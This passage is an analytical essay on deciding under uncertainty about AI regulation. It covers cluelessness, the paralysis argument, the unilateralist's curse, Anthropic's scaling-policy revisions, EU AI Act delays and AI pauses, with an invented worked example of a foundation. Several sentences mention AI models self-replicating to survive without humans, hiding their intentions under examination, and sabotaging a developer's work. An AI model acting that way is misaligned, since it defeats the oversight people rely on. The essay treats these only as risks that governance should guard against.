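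### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that people cannot know whether their actions do good overall. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a simple form of the problem from a complex one.

Her example of the simple form is stopping to help an old lady across the road. Stopping slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds can change which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do will follow partly from your decision, and will matter far more than one safe crossing. These effects do not fade over time, because the number of people affected keeps growing. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If an act had 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total would on average be about 80 away from zero.

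Greaves answers that you have no more reason to expect the good effects from stopping than from walking on. You should therefore treat the two possibilities as equally likely, so the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the expected value of either choice. The safe crossing is still a reason to help. This argument depends on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour might put the chance of red at one half, because the cover is either red or not, or at one tenth, because there are ten colours. But Greaves thinks the principle is much less troublesome in cases like the old lady's, where the two possibilities are mirror images.

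Licensing is a case of complex cluelessness. The staff have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no agreed way to weigh them. Preventing a disaster and sheltering large companies are not symmetrical effects, so giving even odds to help and harm would be arbitrary. Greaves holds that the principle of indifference doesn't help here, and that people in this position really are clueless in some sense.

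*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, the foundation may be clueless even about the long-run effects of repainting its offices. That would be disturbing, but it would be no special reason to postpone a decision about licensing.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Someone who can't honestly name a single probability may still be able to give a range. Suppose the staff put the chance that the campaign would do good between 30 and 70 per cent, and keep the earlier values of +100 for success and −80 for harm. The campaign's expected value is then −26 at the bottom of the range and +46 at the top.

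*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) examines a rule for such cases called maximality, which rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Funding the campaign is better than refusing it at 70 per cent and worse at 30 per cent, so the rule permits both. It does not make refusal the default when in doubt. A board that says "we can't know, so we must not act" has applied the rule to funding but not to refusing.

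The rule can favour a postponement that produces information. The earlier study is right 80 per cent of the time, so a favourable report would move the range to between 63 and 90 per cent, and an unfavourable one to between 10 and 37 per cent. The campaign is worth funding above about 44 per cent, so either report would settle the question. If waiting had no downside, studying first would be better than both funding now and refusing, at every probability in the range. Once the chance of losing the opportunity rises above about 10 per cent, funding now becomes better than studying first at the top of the range, and the rule permits the board to do either. This argument supports waiting only if the board uses the delay to carry out the study.

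Many people find the rule too permissive. A commenter in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* objects that once people compare options across all their hypotheses, nearly every option will be permissible. Mogensen argues that the rule threatens many of the rankings of charitable causes that effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time) have drawn up. This is a real drawback, and it may be a reason to look for a better rule. But anyone who rejects maximality and goes back to a single best estimate will have to say whether that estimate is above or below 44 per cent, and act on the answer.

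### The paralysis argument

There is one well-known argument in which ignorance does seem to favour inaction. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, build it from claims that many opponents of purely adding up consequences accept:

1. Almost everything a person does has a vast number of effects on later people that she cannot foresee, and together these matter more than the effects she can foresee.
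2. She has no more reason to expect harm, or benefit, from acting than from sitting still.
3. If she acts, she does the later harm. If she sits still, she only allows whatever happens.
4. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.
5. The reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them by the same amount.

It seems to follow that she should do as little as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving to the supermarket will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000 others, because it changes who is born and who is on the road. If each death she causes counts double, the trip scores −1,000. If she stays at home, just as many people may die and just as many may be saved, but she only allows those deaths, so none count double and she scores zero. Neither buying milk nor saving a child's life would make up the difference.

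MacAskill and Mogensen compare this with rolling a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them earns a dollar, and the roll will either save a life or kill someone. Most people who believe in a constraint against doing harm would say nobody may roll them. But if the first premise is right, everyone takes this kind of gamble whenever they leave the house.

Some readers will object that other people cause the later harms, such as the careless drivers who would not otherwise exist. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator cannot claim that he merely allowed the harm. They are less sure about the third premise, because staying still sometimes counts as doing harm, as when one person sits on another's chest. They admit that they don't know exactly why. If the premise fails, they suspect that some other unappealing way of life, such as never planning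 anything, would take the place of sitting still.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, replies by limiting the constraint. If behaviour does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as far as people can tell beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any given future person as to kill her, so the deaths it happens to cause count no more than deaths it allows. The constraint still applies to someone who poisons a well, because he raises the risk of harm to everyone who drinks from it.

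MacAskill and Mogensen had already discussed a case that challenges this kind of reply. A town can buy an ambulance that will not brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance makes each of them safer. MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still may not use it. Not everyone will agree. Ritov and Baron defended a vaccine with fatal side effects on the same ground, that it made every child safer, and many people would accept such a vaccine. Unruh's limit seems more plausible than a rule against going shopping, even if the ambulance is a difficult case for it.

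MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different response. The argument depends on the foreseeable benefit now being small compared with enormous unforeseeable effects later, so it does not work against actions that aim to improve the distant future, such as preventing human extinction. They cite Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. But on this response, people could avoid paralysis only by devoting almost their whole lives to the long-run future.

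This solution also needs a constraint that no longer applies when enough is at stake. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* describes one that forbids taking one person's organs to save three others but allows killing one person to save billions.

### Whether the argument supports inaction on AI

MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion of the paralysis argument as absurd, and infer that something is wrong with the usual constraints or with the modest view of how much people owe to others. Someone might use the argument to defend a foundation or a legislature that leaves AI alone, but that is the reverse of what MacAskill and Mogensen intend.

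The argument would be a poor defence of postponement even if it worked. The foundation would have to cancel its study as well as the campaign, because hiring researchers also changes who meets whom. Training a frontier model would be harder to justify than the study or the campaign, because the developer would be acting on a much larger scale. And if the campaign aims to prevent a catastrophe that would affect all later generations, it is the kind of action that MacAskill and Mogensen's way out permits.

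A more limited argument for restraint still holds. Suppose any harm the campaign caused would count as harm done by the foundation, and that such harm counts double. At the earlier 60 per cent chance of success, the campaign is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 160, or −4, where before it was worth 28. It would be justified only if its chance of success were above about 62 per cent. A constraint against doing harm can therefore change a close decision, but the staff first have to show that it applies. On Unruh's view, they would need to identify someone whose risk the campaign raises, not just say that they can't foresee everything. An example would be patients who would wait longer for a drug because a licence delayed the model that designed it.

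### When the most optimistic person decides

The reason for restraint is stronger when many people could each take the same step alone. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported rabbits into Australia, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed farmland across the country.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this problem is systematic. Suppose several people want only the common good, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of a step's value. If any one of them can take the step alone, someone will take it whenever the highest estimate is above zero. The highest estimate is usually too high, and the error is likely to grow with the number of people.

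In one of their examples, the step's true value is −1, and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person working alone would mistakenly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. In a group of *n* people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84ⁿ.

| People who can act alone | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
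| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

If five people take a majority vote and keep to the result, they go ahead only when at least three of them make the same mistake, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. The drop is this large only if their errors are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading report, a vote will help much less, but the curse will also be smaller to begin with.

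Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to a vote or a law, or require a higher estimated value before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, one of four people able to act should do so only if she estimates the action's value at more than 1. If she were the only person able to act, she could do so on any estimate above zero.

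The curse matters most when the step is irreversible, as when a company publishes a model that others have decided to keep private. One legislator, by contrast, cannot pass a licensing law alone. The foundation's grant falls between these cases. If the coalition has applied to five funders and four have refused because they expect the campaign to backfire, the fifth should treat their refusals as evidence that it might. If they refused because they had spent their budgets, their refusals are not evidence about licensing. Even if she funds the campaign by mistake, the legislature still has to agree before there is a law, so she should worry more about harm the campaign could do without one, such as making AI safety a partisan issue.

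Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, when any one of several people can block a step. Suppose a good law, worth +1, needs the approval of five separate bodies, each with the same errors as before. At least one will wrongly reject it 58 per cent of the time. A legislator whose committee can stop the bill should therefore be as wary of her pessimism as a lone actor should be of his optimism. In lawmaking, where several bodies usually have to agree, the curse may well lead to too little action.

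If five AI companies each decide honestly whether a more powerful system would be safe to build, the one that sees the least danger will build it. Real companies also stand to profit, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites an argument by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that fierce competition will make them give up safety for speed. A model based only on honest judgments leaves out both pressures, so it probably understates the danger. A vote among the companies would not be a fair test either. Bostrom and colleagues note that counting only those able to act can leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the step unwise. The vote would also leave out everyone else whom the system might harm.

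Joint restraint has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research. Unlike a legislature that postpones a licensing law, the microbiologists stopped the work itself while they decided on the rules.

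States might find it harder to agree than microbiologists did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Critics replied that any state would gain by breaking such a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium is in a state's own interest. But a state's view of its interest depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is, so an agreement would need some way of dealing with the most optimistic state, which might still go ahead.

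The curse can also become an excuse for conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly show that people would have done better to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg. Both replies seem fair. They also suggest that an employee who discovers that her company is hiding a dangerous fault should not be put off by her colleagues' silence, since the people it could harm, such as hospital patients, would want to know.

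### Choosing the least bad worst case

People who have no probabilities to work with sometimes use a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published by Lawfare, uses it to argue that governments should regulate AI now rather than wait. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something similar from advanced AI at 10 per cent or more. He grants that this is a rough guess, but points out that governments also act on rough estimates about pandemics and climate change.

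He is right that an imprecise risk can still justify a rule. But whether maximin supports the rule depends on which worst cases someone has thought to list. The figures below are invented, and each row adds to the list in the row above.

| Worst cases on the list | Regulate now | Wait | Maximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules slow down useful products; an unregulated model causes a catastrophe | −50 | −1,000 | Regulate |
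| Rules drive training to a country without safeguards, and the catastrophe happens there | −1,000 | −1,000 | Neither |
| A licence gives one company permanent control of the technology, and it abuses that control | −1,200 | −1,000 | Wait |

The likelihood of these events does not change from the first row to the last. An opponent of regulation can reverse the answer by imagining one more disaster, and a supporter can reverse it again. Both could easily think of one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI development carries several independent catastrophic risks, some of which could arise long after people have built artificial general intelligence. Making AI systems pursue the right goals would remove only one of these risks, so any honest list of possible outcomes will probably include some catastrophe.

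Maximin also leaves out the main benefit that Tokson expects from regulation. If a law cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 5, the worst case would still be extinction, so maximin would not favour the law. Tokson avoids this problem by saying that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. That rule is better, but applying it means comparing likelihoods, at least roughly. He also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it delayed were greater than the harms it prevented, and they couldn't judge that by looking only at worst cases.

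The foundation could still make some use of the lists. It could ask critics of licensing to write down the worst case for funding the campaign and the coalition to write down the worst case for waiting, and require both to explain how each disaster would happen. If the same disaster appears on both lists, the staff can ask which choice makes it less likely, and they may be able to answer without giving a number.

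## Setting the terms of a justified postponement

If the foundation decides to wait for its study, it should write down, before the researchers start, why it is waiting and what would make it stop. This needs only one page, and without it the board that meets in December 2027 will have to reconstruct its reasons from memory, when every member already has an opinion about the results.

| What the board writes down | What this guards against |
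|---|---|
| The open question | Waiting to "understand more", which can go on forever |
| The result that would change the choice | A study that cannot affect the decision, and a standard of proof that rises later |
| What the board expects to happen meanwhile | Failing to notice when events outrun the forecast |
| Interim measures | Losing the opportunity, or allowing avoidable harm, before the answer arrives |
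| A review date | Hesitating indefinitely |
| A trigger for acting earlier | Keeping to the date after it has become too late |
| The person responsible | Everyone assuming that somebody else is reading the results |
| What happens if the date passes without agreement | Letting one side win by prolonging the argument |

The result that would change the choice is usually the hardest term to write. "Evidence that licensing works" is too vague, because supporters and critics could both claim that the same report supports them. "Small developers left the market in at least half of the licensing schemes studied" is much better, even though half is an arbitrary figure. The board can argue about the figure now, before anyone knows which side it will help.

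A trigger has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, that testing it takes six months, and that putting safeguards in place takes another six. If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so the trigger has to be set at 20 hours. METR's tests cannot yet measure even 20 hours reliably. For now, a funder would do better to use events that anyone can observe as triggers, such as a scheduled vote on a bill.

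Any rule for what happens if the board misses its decision date favors one side. If the grant lapses unless a majority votes for it, opponents can win by prolonging the discussion. Supporters can do the same if the grant goes out unless a majority votes against it. The board should normally set the default to whichever option looks better on current evidence, since an inconclusive study gives it no reason to change its mind. On the staff's earlier figures, that option is funding the campaign.

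### Promising to stop if a model becomes dangerous

AI developers and governments can make conditional commitments of the same kind. In 2023, during a debate about pausing frontier development immediately, some people proposed a conditional pause instead. Developers would have to stop improving a model when standard tests showed, with a margin for error, that it was becoming dangerous. They could continue once they had given enough evidence that the harm would not occur. For example, the pause might start when a model could do 80 per cent of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80 per cent reliability.

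Supporters thought a pause triggered by a failed test would be easier to agree on than an immediate one, because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. They also expected researchers to have more capable models to study when the pause began. One reply was that governments would have to start negotiating long before any model failed a test.

Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this kind in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy promised several levels of safeguards, stricter for more capable models, but left the highest levels largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to follow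 the safety procedures.

Some of this worked as the company hoped. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. But in version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

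### Why Anthropic changed its terms

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

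Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

The ambiguity is a weaker reason than it looks. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it introduced the safeguards as a precaution, at a cost it calls reasonable. So a conditional promise can hold even when the tests are unclear, as long as caution is affordable. The laboratory trial is a more serious warning. It applies to the foundation too, because a 12-month study of frontier models will describe models that are a year old.

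The difficulty of acting alone is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause. But Anthropic says it recognised from the start that a single company probably could not implement some later safeguards, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. It should therefore have said more clearly what it would do if they were not.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A reader commenting on the post recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy that way. People who take a job or decide not to campaign for a law because of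 a promise need to know how easily the company can withdraw it.

Under the new terms, whether Anthropic promises to delay depends on its competitors. "Highly capable" roughly means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
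| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The case in the last row seems both likely and dangerous. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may not often have clear evidence that nobody is close.

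Anthropic also does most of the judging itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They publish their comments but cannot stop a model.

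By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the new policy four times. One revision strengthened it by letting the trust ask for an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause in cases the policy does not cover. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

Nine months after giving up the promise, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model anyway. The delay has a date and substantial interim measures, two of the terms a good postponement needs. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has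 also paused the general release of new advanced models.

But Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress on safety to begin. Similarly, Amodei writes that if the company ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That is a kind of trigger, but nobody outside the company can observe it. The November delay is good evidence that a company may pause without having promised to, but a regulator could not have planned around it.

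Anthropic has found smaller promises easier to keep. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it would judge the result by comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. The question, the test and the date were clear beforehand. But the company judged the result itself, and success did not require it to hold back a product.

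### New dates for the EU's high-risk rules

The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act to fixed dates. The postponed rules require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. For uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, the rules will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models.

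The main argument for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that help companies comply. A medical software company might have had to guess what a regulator would accept, then redo the work when the standards came out. This is a much better reason for waiting than a general wish to understand AI, because people can check whether the standards exist.

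Opponents replied that people who apply for jobs or loans will go without the protections for another 16 months. Companies that prepared on time gain nothing for it, and those that did not may expect another extension. The standards are only one way to comply, so companies could have met the duties without them, though with more difficulty. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their makers later change them significantly. Some systems that companies sell during the extra months may therefore never have to meet the duties.

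The European Commission originally proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. That plan had both a trigger and a fallback if the trigger never came. Its drawback was that companies could not tell when the duties would start until the Commission decided.

The postponement was probably defensible for companies that could not tell how to comply, but the EU should not have had to leave everyone else unprotected in the meantime. For instance, it could have kept the original date for duties that do not depend on the missing standards. The better test of its good faith will come in 2027. If the standards are late again and legislators move the dates for the same reason, companies will have learned that they can avoid a duty as long as nobody is ready for it.

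### Signs that a postponement is failing

A second postponement can be reasonable, for example if a researcher falls ill or a survey needs another month. The board should worry if it postpones again for the same reason and still cannot say which result it is waiting for. A useful rule is to allow one extension, with a new date, and only for a result the board can name.

It is harder to tell when someone is raising the standard of proof. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is an example. In February 2026 the company defined it as the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant progress in what AI systems can do overall, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if the pace of progress stayed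 constant, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools.

Both changes ruled out a reading of the threshold that would have made it easier to cross. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that this has "proven difficult to operationalize", which may well be true. In November, after examining the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This is a different measurement and does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it gives outsiders a reason to want someone other than Anthropic to decide whether it has.

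Earlier, in 2024, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring those safeguards to keep out sophisticated insiders. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient".

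Anthropic gave reasons for each change, saying that the three-month limit had forced teams to rush their tests and that these dangers did not depend much on insiders stealing a model. It has also become more cautious when a threshold was unclear. When it could not easily rule out that its models had reached an earlier threshold for AI research, it began publishing reports on the risk that the models would sabotage its work.

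Outsiders could judge such revisions more easily if the company applied both the old threshold and the new one for a while. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why the change was right in that case. The foundation can do the same with its study. If board members want stronger evidence when the report arrives, the minutes should record what they would have decided under the original test.

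A study is probably pointless if the staff cannot fill in the line for the result that would change the choice, or if they fill it in with something no researcher could find out in a year. Another sign is that the board asks a different question as soon as the researchers answer the original one.

When a trigger depends on the judgement of the party it binds, the foundation or regulator should look for someone with less at stake to make that judgement. An outside adviser can decide whether the trigger has occurred, while the board still decides what to do next. A completely independent adviser is hard to find, since advisers may hope for more work, but one who loses nothing by confirming the trigger is still a better judge than a company waiting to release its product.

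### A temporary pause that nobody ends

Since at least 2023, people have raised the opposite fear, that a temporary pause in AI development could become permanent by default. Bostrom illustrated this fear with his hesitant swimmer. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the German government ordered a three-month moratorium that shut the country's oldest reactors. They never restarted, and Germany later closed all the others.

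An AI pause could follow the same course if the conditions for ending it were impossible to meet. Suppose a law let training resume once developers proved their next models were safe. Proof might take decades if the main worry is that a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. Officials might also be afraid to lift the pause because of the explosive progress that Bostrom warns could follow. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as losing their jobs, would also want to keep the pause. And as training became cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce it.

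In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a contributor to Anima Labs who writes as antra argues that politics makes unpausing "virtually impossible" and that rational people can predict this, which would give companies a reason to evade a pause from the start. The post's author, who had supported pausing, became more wary but still thought a pause could work if it was planned carefully in advance.

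Some pauses have ended, so "virtually impossible" is too strong a description of ending one. The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA research resumed it after Asilomar, and OpenAI restarted its training in October 2026. But in both cases, the people who had to end the pause were the ones who wanted to get back to work. A government that imposes a pause on others has less reason to end it, so the conditions of the pause matter more.

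This fear and the complaint about postponed safety rules both arise because legislatures tend to end up with whichever option needs no vote. Without a further vote, a postponed licensing law is not enacted and a pause with no end date continues. A legislature that orders a pause should therefore complete the same record and name evidence that a careful developer could realistically provide.

The default on the final date should depend on which mistake would be easier to correct. If resuming training could cause a catastrophe, it makes sense for the pause to continue when legislators disagree, but they should have to debate and defend it in public every six months. If the danger is limited and the pause is delaying useful medicine, it should expire unless legislators renew it.

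### The foundation's record

The foundation might complete its page as follows. It has followed the earlier advice to separate the coalition's proposals, so the postponement covers only a power to refuse permission to train. The names, dates and figures are invented.

| Item | Entry, signed by the board on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open question | Would a power to refuse permission to train prevent dangerous training runs, or mainly shelter large companies and send training abroad? |
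| Result that would change the choice | Turn the campaign down if, in at least half of the licensing schemes studied, small firms left the market and safety did not improve. Also turn it down if two or more of the five leading developers could escape the law by moving their training abroad within a year. Otherwise fund it. |
| Expected default | No national licensing law by December 2027. Time horizons between 3 and 17 times as long as today. No other funder pays for this campaign (staff telephoned them on 3 December). |
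| Interim measures | Fund the campaign for registration and incident reporting now. Pay the coalition to draft the licensing clauses and keep its staff. Tell other funders that the foundation is not asking them to wait. |
| Review dates | First findings on 1 June 2027, final report on 15 November, board vote on 7 December. |
| Trigger for earlier action | The legislature schedules a hearing on licensing, a frontier model causes a death, or the coalition says it will have to close. The board then votes within 14 days. An outside adviser decides whether a trigger has occurred. |
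| Person responsible | Maria Lindqvist, programme officer. Her deputy is Daniel Osei. |
| If the date passes without agreement | The licensing grant goes out on 3 January 2028 unless a majority has voted against it and published its reasons. The board may extend the date once, by up to three months, for a result it can name. |

A death would trigger a vote rather than an automatic payment, because people who have just seen a loss may favour action for its own sake. The board would still have to ask whether licensing could have prevented the death. The coalition's possible closure is on the list because the coalition could not use a favourable report if its staff had already left.

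The rule for a missed date favours the campaign, as critics of licensing may object, because the staff began with a 60 per cent estimate that the campaign would do good. If they had begun at 30 per cent, the grant should lapse instead. The board also cannot use a well-completed page to show that waiting was the right choice, since that still depends on the chance of losing the opportunity.

### Waiting with nothing to do in the meantime

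Interim measures are unnecessary when nothing of value can be lost while waiting for the answer. Suppose a state agency has to choose a form for developers to report accidents. A standards body is about to publish one that other states will probably use, and the duty to report does not start until the summer.

| Item | Entry, signed by the agency on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open question | Should developers use the agency's draft form or the standards body's form, due on 29 January 2027? |
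| Result that would change the choice | Use the standards body's form if it asks for everything in the agency's draft. |
| Expected default | The duty to report starts on 1 June 2027. |
| Interim measures | None. No developer has to use the form before June, and hospitals can already report urgent faults by telephone. |
| Review date | 8 February 2027. |
| Trigger for earlier action | The legislature brings the start of the duty forward. |
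| Person responsible | The head of the reporting office. |
| If the date passes without agreement | The agency uses its own draft. |

The missing information will arrive whether or not the agency does anything, and waiting for it leaves almost four months to put the form online. An interim form would do some harm, because developers would have to prepare for it and might then have to start again. If the duty to report had already begun, the agency should issue its own draft at once and replace it later, since a report on an imperfect form could still warn a hospital in time.
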